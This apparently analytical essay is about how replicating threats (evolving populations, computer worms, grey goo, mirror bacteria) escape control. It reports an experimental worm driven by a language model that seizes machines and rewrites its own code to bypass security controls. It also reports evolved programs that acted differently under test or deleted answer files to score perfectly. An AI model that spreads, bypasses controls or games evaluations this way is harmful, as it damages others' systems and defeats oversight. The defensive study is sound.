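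Orr and Unckless (2008), in *Population Extinction and the Genetics of Adaptation*, derived a simple approximation for the probability of rescue by a new mutation:

*P = 1 − exp(−2sNu/r)*

*N* is the size of the population when the attack begins, and *r* is the fraction by which the ordinary type shrinks in each generation from then on. *u* is the probability that a newborn carries a resistance mutation. *s* is the resistant type's growth rate under attack, so *s* = 0.1 means that a resistant individual leaves 1.1 offspring on average. (Orr and Unckless use *s* for the advantage over the ordinary type, which in this notation is *s + r*.)

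The formula comes from counting mutants. If the population shrinks by a fraction *r* per generation, about *N/r* ordinary individuals live between the start of the attack and extinction, and they produce about *Nu/r* resistant mutants. Most of these die out by chance while they are still rare. Each has a probability of roughly 2*s* of founding a lasting lineage, so the expected number of successful mutants is 2*sNu/r*. If successes are rare and independent, the probability of having none is the exponential in the formula.

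If *s* = 0.1, *r* = 0.1 and *u* is one in a billion, a population of one billion produces about ten resistant mutants as it shrinks. About two of them succeed on average, so the population will probably survive (*P* is about 0.86). A population of ten million produces a tenth of a mutant on average and will almost certainly disappear (*P* is about 0.02). The two populations have the same biology and shrink at the same rate, but they differ in mutation supply, the number of new mutants a population produces per generation, which is *N* times *u*.

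A population that evolution eventually rescues can look nearly defeated for many generations. In *The Population Genetics of Evolutionary Rescue*, Orr and Unckless (2014) calculated the average size over time of populations that survive. With the figures above, a population of one billion falls to about 100,000 after roughly 100 generations, then takes about another 100 to regain its original size. Anyone counting at the low point would see a 99.99% reduction and might well conclude that the campaign had nearly succeeded.

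### Variants that were there all along

The formula's largest omission is resistant variants that exist before the attack. A mutation that helps under attack is often a handicap beforehand, so selection keeps it rare, but new mutations keep replacing the lost copies. If *c* is the size of the handicap, Orr and Unckless's fuller result, put in the same symbols, is

*P = 1 − exp(−2Nu · [s/r + ln(1 + s/c)])*

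The table uses the same figures as before and a handicap of 1%.

| Population at the start of the attack | *P* from new mutations only | *P* including variants already present |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| 100 million | 0.18 | 0.49 |
| 1 billion | 0.86 | more than 0.99 |

Existing variants also make a stronger attack less useful. If the attack makes the ordinary type shrink by 50% per generation instead of 10%, the billion-strong population has less time to produce new mutants, and the chance that new mutants rescue it falls from 0.86 to 0.33. Yet its overall chance of survival stays above 0.99, because the variants already present don't depend on how fast the ordinary type dies. *Adapt or perish* (2020) considers the extreme case, in which an abrupt change stops the ordinary type from reproducing at all and only mutants already present can rescue the population.

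Tuberculosis shows how large the mutation supply can be in a real opponent. According to *Spontaneous Emergence of Multiple Drug Resistance in Tuberculosis before and during Therapy* (Colijn, Cohen and colleagues, 2011), a patient usually has between 100 million and 10 billion bacilli by the time the disease is evident. Resistance to a given drug arises about once in every million to billion divisions, so resistant bacilli very likely exist before the first dose. The supply is even larger in HIV. *Evolutionary rescue* (Alexander, Martin and colleagues, 2014) notes that every possible single-letter change to the virus's genome should arise many times a day in an untreated patient.

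Doctors respond by giving several drugs at once, because a bacillus resistant to one drug will still die from another, and a mutant resistant to both is far rarer. Researchers used to multiply the two mutation rates for the main tuberculosis drugs, which gives about one double mutant in 10^16 divisions. Colijn and colleagues found that this underestimates the risk, because bacilli resistant to one drug multiply before treatment and can then pick up the second mutation. Many bacilli also die, so a population has gone through more divisions than its size suggests. They estimate the probability that doubly resistant bacilli arise before treatment at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 per patient. That is thousands of times higher than earlier estimates, but still far lower than for resistance to any single drug, which is nearly certain.

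If the same two drugs were used one after the other, the population would have time to adapt to each. Choosing to use them together takes foresight, which selection lacks. People can use this advantage only if they have several measures ready at the start, and those measures fail for different reasons.

### Other limits of the formula

Orr and Unckless's formula covers resistance that takes one mutation. Rescue is harder when it takes several, though *Polygenic and monogenic adaptation drive evolutionary rescue* describes how populations can also survive through small changes in many genes. Bacteria can acquire genes from one another, including from other species, so they don't have to wait for their own mutations. *Impacts of limits to adaptation on population and community persistence* (Chevin and Bridle, 2025) explains that crowding can either hinder or help survival. It can hold down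 a population that is already struggling, but it also allows the competitive release that helps resistant cancer cells.

Chevin and Bridle also point out that new mutations determine the outcome only over a fairly narrow range of pressure. If the pressure is mild, the population persists without adapting, and if it is severe enough, the population dies out anyway. Harsher conditions may also reduce the number of mutations that would help.

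A larger mutation supply doesn't speed up adaptation indefinitely. *Evolution of Ivermectin Resistance in the Nematode Model Caenorhabditis elegans* simulates roundworms evolving resistance to ivermectin, a drug against parasites. Populations of 200 probably had too few mutations for selection to act on. In populations of 1,000 or 2,000, resistant mutants competed with one another, and those with larger effects tended to win.

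Still, within the range where new mutations matter, the chance of rescue depends heavily on the size of the population when the attack begins. A population that doubles every 30 minutes grows from ten million to one billion in about three and a half hours. Delaying the attack by that long would raise the chance of rescue by a new mutation from 2% to 86%.

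## Can fast copying outrun a response?

A population can also escape control without adapting, by growing before anyone acts. Containing a fixed replicator, such as a basic computer worm, depends on applying a working countermeasure before the copies have reached most of the machines they can infect.

### The logistic model

Suppose that a worm can infect *N* computers and has already infected a share *i* of them. Each infected machine contacts others at random, and would infect *β* new machines per second if all the vulnerable ones were still clean. Only a share 1 − *i* of them are, so

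*di/dt = β · i · (1 − i)*

Epidemiologists use the same equation for infectious disease. Early on, nearly every vulnerable machine is clean and the number of infected ones doubles at a steady interval, *d* = 0.693/*β*. Later, most contacts land on machines that already have the worm, and growth slows to nothing. Starting from one infected machine, the time to reach a share *f* of the vulnerable ones is

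*t = d · log₂[(N − 1) · f/(1 − f)]*

A larger target population delays a worm only slightly, because the time needed to spread grows with the logarithm of the population's size. A worm that doubles every minute takes about 17 minutes to reach half of 100,000 machines and about 20 minutes to reach half of a million. Likewise, detecting an outbreak when it is a hundred times smaller gives defenders fewer than seven extra doublings in which to respond.

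### The Slammer worm

The Slammer worm, also called Sapphire, began to spread shortly before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003 through a flaw in Microsoft database software. It was 376 bytes long, and each copy sent itself to random internet addresses without waiting for replies, so only the capacity of the infected machine's connection limited how fast it could send. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, estimated that the number of infected machines at first doubled every 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. Their monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour, a lower bound on the number infected.

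With 75,000 vulnerable machines and a doubling time of 8.5 seconds, the logistic equation gives these times:

| Share of vulnerable machines infected | Time from the first infection |
|---|---|
| 1% | 81 seconds |
| 10% | 111 seconds |
| 50% | 138 seconds |
| 90% | 165 seconds |

The doubling time is less certain than the stated margin of error suggests. Moore and colleagues derived it from an estimate that each copy infected seven new machines per minute, or one every 8.5 seconds. But new copies start infecting others at once, so in the logistic model that rate implies a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. Their figure for scanning speed, about 4,000 addresses per second per copy, implies a doubling time of about 10 seconds. The time to infect a tenth of the machines is therefore between about 75 and 130 seconds.

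The real worm then spread more slowly than the model predicted. After about three minutes the copies had filled so much of the network's capacity that they were slowing one another down, and Slammer took up to ten minutes to reach 90% of its targets. Network operators reacted quickly by ordinary standards. Within an hour, many of them were filtering out the worm's traffic, which was easy to recognise and used a channel little else depended on. Moore and colleagues concluded that the filters reduced the load on the network but did not limit the spread, which had ended because almost no vulnerable machines were left.

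Nothing that limited Slammer's damage was a reaction to the worm. It carried no destructive instructions, and the harm came from its flood of traffic, which caused flight cancellations. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it also disrupted cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call centre near Seattle. Nicholas Weaver, one of the researchers, said in a San Diego Supercomputer Center press release that a slightly larger version could have erased the hard drives of infected machines. The flawed software that Slammer exploited was also fairly uncommon. By comparison, Code Red, a slower worm from 2001, infected more than 359,000 machines.

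The Slammer worm could have been worse if it had stopped scanning after ten minutes. Moore and colleagues estimate that people would then have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the 75,000 infected machines.

But some owners had protected their machines before Slammer appeared. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier, in July 2002, and patched machines were safe however fast the worm copied itself. Partial patching would also have slowed the worm's spread among unpatched machines. If owners had patched 90% of the vulnerable machines, leaving 7,500, nine out of ten contacts that had caused infections would have failed. The doubling time would have risen to 85 seconds, and the worm would have taken about 14 minutes instead of two to infect a tenth of the machines still vulnerable.

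### The reaction time that containment needs

In *Internet Quarantine* (2003), Moore, Shannon and colleagues asked how quickly a defence would have to act against a worm that was already spreading. They simulated a worm modelled on Code Red, with 360,000 vulnerable machines and each infected machine trying ten random addresses per second. They defined reaction time as the time needed to detect the worm, tell every participant and switch on the defence. They counted a defence as fully effective if, in 95% of simulated outbreaks, the worm had infected no more than 1% of the vulnerable machines after 24 hours.

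One defence blocks all traffic from machines known to carry the worm. To be fully effective, it had to act within 20 minutes of each infection, because an infected machine in the simulation found a new victim about once every 20 minutes. If the defence cuts machines off sooner, each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average, and the outbreak dies out.

The other defence filters out every message that contains the worm's content, and it had to start within two hours. It allows more time than blocking sources because one description of the worm stops all its copies, including those on machines that nobody knows about. This advantage depends on the copies being alike. Filtering would be no better than blocking sources against a worm that rewrote itself completely for every victim.

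Faster worms leave much less time:

| Addresses tried per second by each infected machine | Share of machines the defence must protect | Time to block infected sources | Time to filter content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 20 minutes | 2 hours |
| 100 | 90% | 3 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 1,000 | 90% | not given | 2 minutes |

Each copy of the Slammer worm scanned an average of about 4,000 addresses per second, though it had fewer vulnerable machines to hit. The logistic equation implies that keeping it below 1% of those machines would have required filters everywhere within about 80 seconds.

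These figures are also the most favourable, since they assume that every network takes part. Moore and colleagues then simulated filtering by only the 100 largest networks, which cover about 99% of the routes between vulnerable machines. A worm trying 100 addresses per second still infected at least 18% of its targets, even when the networks reacted in under a second, because it spread through the few routes that nobody was filtering. Against the slower Code Red-style worm, filtering by the 40 largest networks kept infections below 5% when they reacted within two hours. When three quarters of all customer networks filtered their own traffic instead, the worm still infected more than 25% of its targets.

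So people could lose this race if they respond well in some places but not everywhere. They could also lose if the response depends on people acting during the outbreak, since after the 2001 outbreak it took people sixteen days to repair most of the affected machines. Moore and colleagues argued for defences that people design before an outbreak and that then respond automatically.

### Self-copying machines and waste heat

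A computer worm needs little besides bandwidth to copy itself, but a physical replicator also needs raw material and energy. In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000), the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas used these needs to estimate limits on how fast "grey goo" could turn living things into more of itself. He calls this process ecophagy, or the eating of the biosphere.

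Nobody has built a microscopic machine that copies itself by consuming living things. Freitas estimated that the simplest one would contain about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. If copying speed were the only limit, the descendants of a single machine could consume all life on Earth in about two hours. Machines drifting at wind speed from one starting point would need about a month to cover the planet, but with a million starting points they would need 40 minutes.

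Heat is a tighter limit. Freitas assumed that building a kilogram of machine releases about 100 megajoules, and most of that heat comes at the end, when the last doubling converts about half the biosphere. Earth can shed heat only by radiating it into space, so the shortest possible last doubling depends on how hot the surface gets:

*t = E / (4πR²εσT⁴ − S)*

*E* is the heat released in the last doubling, *R* is Earth's radius, *T* is the average surface temperature and *S* is the sunlight the surface absorbs. *ε* measures how well the surface radiates, and *σ* is a physical constant. The model leaves out greenhouse gases and starts from 8°C.

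| Average surface temperature | Shortest last doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Shortest last doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12°C (4°C of warming) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 27°C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100°C, where water boils | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Copying fast therefore makes the machines easy to detect. Freitas thought about 4°C of warming would be detected immediately, and a process that stays at that level takes about 20 months, which leaves time to respond. With 27°C of warming, the machines would reach one part in 100,000 of the biosphere's mass in under two hours, but the last 17 doublings would take about seven months. A process slow enough to escape thermal monitoring would take many years, during which people could find it by sampling soil and water. It would also have to outpace regrowth, which Freitas estimated would mean removing between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass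 every year.

The right-hand column of the table shows how much this depends on wasteful chemistry. The engineer Eric Drexler has argued that nearly reversible processes might release only 0.1 megajoules per kilogram. Freitas replied that nobody knows of a design that could do this, which was a fair answer about the near future but doesn't establish a physical limit.

Freitas also found a harder case, which he called grey dust. These machines would float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight. They could do their damage by blocking out the sun, without eating anything. Starting from a single machine, and ignoring the time needed to spread around the world, they could darken the sky completely in two days. Instruments that detect a 1% loss of sunlight would give only 3.5 hours' warning. More sensitive dust monitors might notice the machines at a hundred-millionth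 of their final mass, but because the machines multiply exponentially, this would extend the warning only to about 14 hours.

Freitas proposes stockpiling robots that do not copy themselves and dropping them from a million sites around the world to drag fine nets through the atmosphere. One sweep would take about a day. The robots could still catch up after the sky had gone dark, because the dust would then be short of light and would stop growing exponentially. But people would need to have built and distributed the robots beforehand, using technology as advanced as the dust. Freitas also recommends constant infrared monitoring from satellites and a moratorium on self-copying hardware that forages for itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a later book, repeats the conclusion that countermeasures should be feasible but would take significant effort.

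Freitas thought such machines were very unlikely to arise by accident, since they would need long and deliberate design. The calculations are therefore more useful as a study of detection than as a forecast. They show that physical limits can make a fast copier detectable, though detection does not help people who have no countermeasure.

### Mirror bacteria

The main worry about mirror bacteria is that we would have no countermeasure. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life uses right-handed DNA and builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would use the opposite forms throughout.

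Some scientists once saw mirror organisms' isolation from ordinary life as a safety feature. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes a proposal by the geneticist George Church and the writer Ed Regis that these organisms could form a separate biology, unable to interact with ordinary life or catch its diseases. In 2024 a group of scientists, 38 of them according to CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir*, warned that this isolation could be dangerous. Natural enemies of bacteria mostly recognise their targets by molecular shape, so an organism with reversed shapes might have no effective enemies.

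Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, describes the concern that antibodies would not work against mirror bacteria, that antibiotics might not either, and that the viruses and single-celled predators that normally limit bacteria might not detect them. Crops, livestock and wild animals could be as exposed as people. According to *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to the subject for microbiologists, a host that cannot clear the infection becomes a warm, nutrient-rich place to grow, so even a mirror bacterium without toxins would be extremely dangerous.

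A mirror bacterium would not have to copy itself unusually fast. If it divided every seven hours, the estimated median for ordinary bacteria in the wild, one cell could have a trillion descendants in twelve days. Ordinary bacteria could do the same, but predators, immune systems and food shortages stop them. Food shortages might hold back mirror bacteria too, since many nutrients have the wrong handedness for them, but *Microbial Primer* argues that hosts contain enough nutrients with no handedness to support their growth.

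All of this is inferred from ordinary biology, and nobody can test it on the whole organism without creating the danger. *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* says it is uncertain how the bacteria would behave in laboratories and clinics, and argues that the discussion has concentrated too much on risks. Speakers at symposia in Japan, described in *Mirror life at the crossroads*, discussed possible benefits, including new drugs and materials, as well as the risk of a release into the environment.

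Estimates of when anyone could make mirror life are fairly consistent. Glickstein and colleagues (2026), in *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life*, published by the research organisation RAND in November, put it at ten to thirty years away. Ireland reported in July that no group was known to be trying to create a mirror organism, but WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) states that scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria. These two accounts may differ mainly in whether they count work on the components. The United Nations' scientific advisory board has concluded that the ability to make mirror life is growing, because laboratories have already built several of the parts.

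There is broad agreement that nobody should make a whole mirror organism, but people disagree about which earlier steps to restrict. Mirror molecules last longer in the body than ordinary ones and could be useful medicines. UNU's *Scientific Advisory Board Brief on Mirror Biology* rates the risks of these molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as extraordinarily high. But progress on mirror molecules, combined with separate work on building ordinary cells from scratch, could let more people build a mirror cell. At a panel reported in GESDA's *Science Diplomacy Week 2026 Day 1* (2026), GESDA adviser Gérard Escher argued for a few clear, narrow prohibitions instead of a sweeping global framework.

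Mirror bacteria pose almost the reverse of the problem with Slammer, where operators had a filter that worked but could not apply it in time. People may have a decade or more to prepare for mirror bacteria, but they have no measure that they trust to work after a release. *Microbial Primer* argues that neither secure laboratories nor present countermeasures would reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Scientists have started to work on detection, and *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards* proposes a test based on the handedness of light. But the strongest response is to stop anyone from making the organism, which people can do only because they can foresee what it would do. If that failed, the bacteria would mutate like any others, so people would face an evolving population rather than a fixed replicator.

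### A worm that works out its own attacks

Computer worms have so far been fixed programs that copy themselves, and patches have been enough to stop them, but some have still caused serious damage. In 2017, WannaCry reached hundreds of thousands of systems within days and disrupted Britain's National Health Service. Later that year, NotPetya caused more than $10 billion in damage, about 1% of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. Both relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months.

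*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., June 2026) describes a prototype worm with no fixed method of attack. It used a language model, free to download and small enough to run on a single graphics processor, to examine each machine and plan an attack on it. If the plan failed, the model tried another. The worm ran the model on processors it had taken over, and copies on weaker devices sent their queries there.

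The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines and left it alone for seven days each time. These are the averages:

| Stage | Machines | Share of the 33 |
|---|---|---|
| The worm correctly identified a weakness | 31.3 | 95% |
| The worm gained full control | 23.1 | 70% |
| The worm installed a working copy of itself | 20.4 | 62% |

Guan and colleagues report that the worm took over 73.8% of the network. That figure matches the 23.1 machines it took over divided by the 31.3 machines where it had found a weakness, so 70% is a better figure for the whole network.

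A single patch would not have stopped this worm, because it could exploit many different weaknesses. One patch was enough to protect a machine against Slammer, but here fixing one flaw would have protected only the machines that had no other weakness. Some of the weaknesses were poor configuration that no software update would fix. The worm could also use newly published information about flaws. On three further machines with flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended, it gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Cleaning up infected machines one at a time might not work either, since the surviving copies could infect them again.

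Defences that do not depend on the particular flaw should hold up better. Guan and colleagues point out that every machine in their test network could reach every other, and that even a basic division into segments would greatly limit the spread. The prototype also behaved in ways that monitoring software could recognise, although a future attacker might design a worm to avoid this behaviour.

The worm was slow because it had to work out each attack, which took hundreds of queries to its language model per target. It took about five days to reach half of the 33 machines, whereas in the logistic model Slammer reaches half of 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The worm's early growth was also roughly linear instead of exponential. Five days is long enough for people to notice and act, though Guan and colleagues expect that time to shrink as hardware and models improve.

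Nobody fought back in the experiment. The researchers had planted at least one weakness in every machine, and the network had no antivirus software or active defence. They designed the experiment to test whether the worm could reason about varied targets, and they say it does not show whether the worm could find rare weak machines in a well-defended network or survive active monitoring. The main runs also used a shared pool of processors, which may have made the worm look faster than it would be with only stolen ones. In a separate test, the worm set up its own language model on a captured machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

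Among the four grades of opponent, the worm comes closest to the third, a planner with no model of power. The researchers gave it the aim of spreading to as many machines as possible, and its plans were about how to take over the next one. It sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls. A fixed replicator cannot do this, and a single copy of the worm did it without selection among many copies.

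The worm is not a clear example of a process without strategic awareness, however, because a language model trained on human writing has probably absorbed a good deal about power and how people respond to attack. Guan and colleagues report no evidence that the worm used this knowledge to prepare for its own removal, but nobody in the experiment was trying to remove it.

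## What has happened when people fought things that evolve?

People have fought evolving opponents with results ranging from complete victory to a standoff that nobody expects to end. Two diseases no longer exist outside laboratories. A flesh-eating fly disappeared from North and Central America but has since returned. Bacteria and crop pests have adapted to nearly everything that doctors and farmers have used on them. In every case the people could plan and their opponents couldn't, so something else must explain why the results differ.

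### Smallpox and rinderpest

Smallpox killed roughly 300 million people in the twentieth century. In 1959, the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the goal of eradicating it, but provided little money until 1967, when it began an intensified programme. There were then 10 to 15 million cases a year. The last person to catch the disease naturally was Ali Maow Maalin, a hospital cook in Somalia, who fell ill in October 1977. WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980.

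The original plan was to vaccinate at least 80% of every population. But in eastern Nigeria in late 1966, a team led by the American doctor William Foege was short of vaccine, so it searched for outbreaks and vaccinated the people around each patient. This stopped transmission well before the team could have reached 80%, and the approach became the standard method.

Smallpox eradication worked because the disease was slow and easy to see. People usually fell ill about 12 days after catching it and spread it mainly once they had a rash. Vaccination within three or four days of exposure usually prevented the disease, so a team that found one patient could protect most of the contacts before they infected anyone else. People could respond in less time than the virus took to pass from one person to the next. Smallpox also had no animal host and no long-term carriers, so once the last chain of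 infection ended, the virus could return only from a laboratory.

Rinderpest, a cattle disease related to measles, killed most of the cattle in large parts of Africa in the 1890s and contributed to a famine that may have killed a third of Ethiopia's people. African governments ran a joint vaccination campaign from 1962 to 1976 and nearly eliminated the disease. Vaccination and monitoring then lapsed, and in the early 1980s the virus spread across the continent again from a few remaining pockets. A global programme that began in 1994 used a vaccine that could survive for weeks without refrigeration, so herders could carry it to remote areas. The last known outbreak was in Kenya in 2001, and the United Nations' food agency declared rinderpest eradicated in 2011.

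Neither smallpox nor rinderpest escaped its vaccine, even though rinderpest is an RNA virus, a type that mutates quickly. *Why does drug resistance readily evolve but vaccine resistance does not?* (Kennedy and Read, 2017) gives two reasons. A vaccine prepares the body before infection, when only a few virus particles are present, whereas doctors usually give a drug to a patient who already carries an enormous population of the pathogen. Far fewer mutations can therefore arise under a vaccine. A vaccinated immune system also attacks many parts of the virus at once, so a variant would have to change several of them together to escape. Treating tuberculosis with several drugs has the same advantage.

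These two successes are exceptions. In the twentieth century, campaigns to eradicate hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria all failed. The yellow fever campaign collapsed after researchers found that the virus also lived in monkeys, which vaccinators and mosquito inspectors could not reach. Mosquitoes evolved resistance to DDT during the malaria campaign, and malaria parasites evolved resistance to chloroquine. The polio campaign has run far past its target year of 2000, partly because most people who catch polio never show symptoms. Smallpox is the only human disease ever eradicated, and it was an unusually favourable target.

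### The screwworm's return

The New World screwworm is a fly that lays its eggs in the wounds of warm-blooded animals. Its larvae eat living flesh and can kill a cow. Mastrangelo and Welch (2012) report in *An Overview of the Components of AW-IPM Campaigns* that a 1935 infestation in the United States involved 230,000 cases.

American entomologists bred screwworm flies in factories, sterilised them with radiation and released them in huge numbers to mate with wild flies. Females usually mate only once, so a female that mates with a sterile male leaves no offspring. Edward Knipling, who developed the idea, used simple arithmetic to show why it might work better than poison.

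Suppose a wild fly population has a million males and would grow fivefold each generation if left alone. One programme kills 90% of the flies in every generation. The other releases nine million sterile males per generation, which compete for mates as well as the wild males do.

| Generation | Wild males, killing 90% | Wild males, releasing 9 million sterile males |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
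| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 250,000 | 132,000 |
| 3 | 125,000 | 9,500 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 50 |
| 5 | 31,250 | none |

The two programmes are equally effective at first, but the sterile males become more effective as wild ones become scarce. *Sex or poison?*, a review of genetic pest control, also notes this. If the wild population can grow fivefold each generation, the sterile males must outnumber the wild ones by more than four to one to shrink it. If the wild males started at three million, the same nine million sterile males would fail, and the wild population would grow by a quarter in the first generation and faster after that.

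The campaign to eradicate the New World screwworm began in Florida in 1957 and in Texas in 1962. It moved through Mexico in the 1980s and reached southern Panama in the late 1990s, according to *Deconstructing the eradication of new world screwworm in North America* (Gutierrez, Ponti and Arias, 2019). Officials combined releases of sterile flies with quarantines and chemical treatment of infested animals. Afterward, they kept releasing sterile flies in Panama as a barrier against screwworms from South America.

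Progress was less steady than these dates suggest. *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* (Gibbs, 2026) dates eradication in the United States to 1966, but the country recorded 95,000 cases in 1972, and the last locally acquired case in the Southwest was in 1982. Some biologists blamed the 1972 outbreak on the factories, where selection favoured flies that bred well indoors and may have made them worse at competing for mates outside, while others blamed the weather. If the factories were to blame, evolution in the factory flies weakened the eradication programme without any new adaptation in the wild flies.

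The wild flies could have evolved too, since a female that avoided sterile males would leave many more offspring. Melon flies on the Japanese island of Okinawa did evolve this way during a similar campaign, with females becoming less willing to mate with sterile males. The campaign still succeeded because its managers released more sterile flies.

The screwworm barrier in Panama failed in 2023. *Of cattle and humans* (Frias, Guerrero-Sanchez and Pfeiffer, 2026) links the failure to illegal cattle trafficking, reduced monitoring during the coronavirus pandemic and disrupted supply chains. Trucks can carry infested cattle much faster than the flies spread unaided. The screwworm reached the Mexican state of Chiapas in November 2024, according to *A mathematical model for the efficient control of the New World screwworm*, and on 3 June 2026 officials confirmed a case in a calf in Texas. It had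 taken about three years to cross a region that people had taken about four decades to clear.

By late October, the reported toll in Mexico and Central America had passed 209,400 animals and 2,850 people, according to CDC's *New World Screwworm Outbreak*. The United States had few cases over the summer, but this was partly luck. Peng and Rosenthal (2026) explain in *Deadly Screwworm Spreads Fast With Milder Weather Fueling Resurgence* that the flies are less active above 100°F (38°C), which Texas and New Mexico often exceeded in July and August. Cases rose as the weather cooled. Charles (2026) reports in *Flesh-Eating Parasite Cases Triple in Terrifying Surge* that the United States had more than 100 cases in November, over half its total since June, and that Mexico had more than 1,500 active cases.

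Releasing sterile flies still works, but *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026) reports that a shortage of them is hampering the response. During the original campaign, a factory in southern Mexico could produce about 500 million a week, but it closed in the early 2010s, when it seemed no longer necessary. A plant in Texas that will be able to release 300 million a week should open in April 2027. The screwworm's life cycle can be as short as three weeks, so it could complete six or seven generations between the November surge and the opening of the plant.

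The screwworm did not need to adapt for any of this to happen. It survived in South America, and people's defences weakened until it could get through. The fly can adapt, and has evolved resistance to several insecticides. The sterile males succeeded because they were hard to adapt to and one programme used them across whole regions.

### Antibiotics

The fight against bacteria has followed the opposite pattern, with quick victories that do not last. British doctors began using the antibiotic methicillin in 1959, and researchers reported *Staphylococcus aureus* that resisted it in 1961. Harkins and colleagues (2017) compared the genomes of early samples and concluded that these bacteria had acquired the resistance gene in the mid-1940s, more than a decade before methicillin existed. Heavy use of penicillin had probably selected for it. Resistant bacteria therefore already existed when doctors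 began using methicillin, as in the calculations on evolutionary rescue.

Bacteria can also speed up their own adaptation. *Resistance potentiators* (MacLean, Mulkern and Shaw, 2026) describes how antibiotics damage bacterial cells and trigger stress responses, some of which make DNA copying less accurate. The mutation rate then rises under attack and falls again once the bacteria have adapted. Simple rescue formulas treat this rate as fixed, so they may understate the bacteria's chance of survival. Bacteria also get many resistance genes from one another through plasmids, small loops of DNA that pass between cells. MacLean and colleagues suggest that doctors could combine antibiotics with drugs that block these mechanisms, an approach that has slowed the evolution of resistance in experiments.

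A large international study in *The Lancet* in 2024 estimated that drug resistance directly caused 1.14 million deaths in 2021, and that 4.71 million people died with a resistant infection that played some part in their deaths. The first figure estimates how many deaths would have been avoided if the same infections had responded to drugs, and the second how many would have been avoided if those infections had not happened. The study projected that resistance would directly cause 1.91 million deaths a year by 2050.

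But in the same study, deaths from resistance among children under five fell by more than half between 1990 and 2021, largely because vaccines, clean water and better care prevented infections. Deaths among people over 70 rose by more than 80% over the same period. Resistance has made antibiotics less useful, but people have other ways to fight infection that do not depend on killing bacteria inside a patient.

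Eradication has never been a realistic aim here. Many dangerous bacteria live harmlessly in the gut or on the skin of healthy people, and an antibiotic taken for one infection selects for resistance among them. People also need many of their bacteria. Millions of doctors, patients and farmers decide separately when to use the drugs. Each gets the benefit of an extra dose but bears only part of the harm from the resistance it promotes.

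### The diamondback moth

Chemical attack failed even more clearly against the diamondback moth, whose caterpillars eat cabbages and related crops. It was among the first crop pests to evolve resistance to DDT, on Java in the early 1950s. *Stability of the Darwinian Dynamics* (Satouri, Rezaei and Staňková, 2025) ranks it first among the 20 most insecticide-resistant insects, with resistance to about 100 active chemicals.

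The moth and the screwworm both have life cycles of about two to three weeks in warm weather, so a short life cycle doesn't explain why only the screwworm disappeared from half a continent. One difference is that screwworms are sparse. Mastrangelo and Welch put wild populations at no more than about 200 females per square kilometre. A single cabbage field can hold far more moths, so resistant mutants appear more often. Cabbage growers also spray independently, often using one product until it fails before switching to the next, which gives the moth time to adapt to each in turn.

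Some growers have had better results with parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in the caterpillars. Heavy spraying kills the wasps, so farmers who spray less may do better. Unlike an insecticide, the wasps can also evolve in response to the moth. The moth persists everywhere and by some estimates costs $4–5 billion a year, but people still grow plenty of cabbage.

### Digital organisms that played dead

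People in these campaigns had only a rough view of their opponents. Charles Ofria, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, could see everything in the population of small, self-copying computer programs he was trying to control. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) includes his story and 31 others from researchers who evolve programs.

Ofria was using self-copying programs to study how organisms come to withstand harmful mutations when mutation rates are high. Programs that performed certain tasks ran faster, and so copied themselves faster. To keep this advantage from confusing his results, he tried to remove every mutation that sped up copying. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

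Copying rates stayed constant for a while, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always gave the organisms the same inputs. Some had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying, so they looked harmless when tested but copied quickly everywhere else.

He changed the test to draw its inputs from the same random distribution as the normal environment. This removed the clue and helped, but copying rates kept rising. The organisms had started to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. One that did a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test, and if it passed, it had an advantage over its ancestors in the normal environment. The system tested organisms only when they mutated, so the unmutated offspring of a mutant that passed were not tested.

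Ofria finally stopped measuring mutants in a separate test. Instead, he tracked copying rates along each family line as the organisms lived, and deleted any organism that would have copied itself faster than its ancestors. This worked because any advantage an organism gained showed up in the rates he was tracking.

The organisms had no model of Ofria or of deletion, although their behaviour in the first two rounds looks like deception. Those that behaved differently under the test inputs survived, and the others did not. Barnyard grass came to look like rice in the same way. Evading a test is therefore weak evidence of strategic awareness.

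Lehman and colleagues describe several other evolved programs that exploited their tests. One deleted the file of correct answers, after which the scoring system gave it and all its competitors perfect marks. Others slept forever to stay within a limit on processor time. In these cases too, researchers eventually won by changing the score or forbidding the behaviour.

The collection can't show how often people win such contests, because its editors chose stories for being surprising, and researchers may have been less likely to submit stories about problems they never solved. Ofria also had advantages that nobody has against a real pathogen. He could pause the simulation, inspect any individual, reliably delete whatever he chose and start again. Even so, he needed three attempts to beat programs far simpler than a bacterium.

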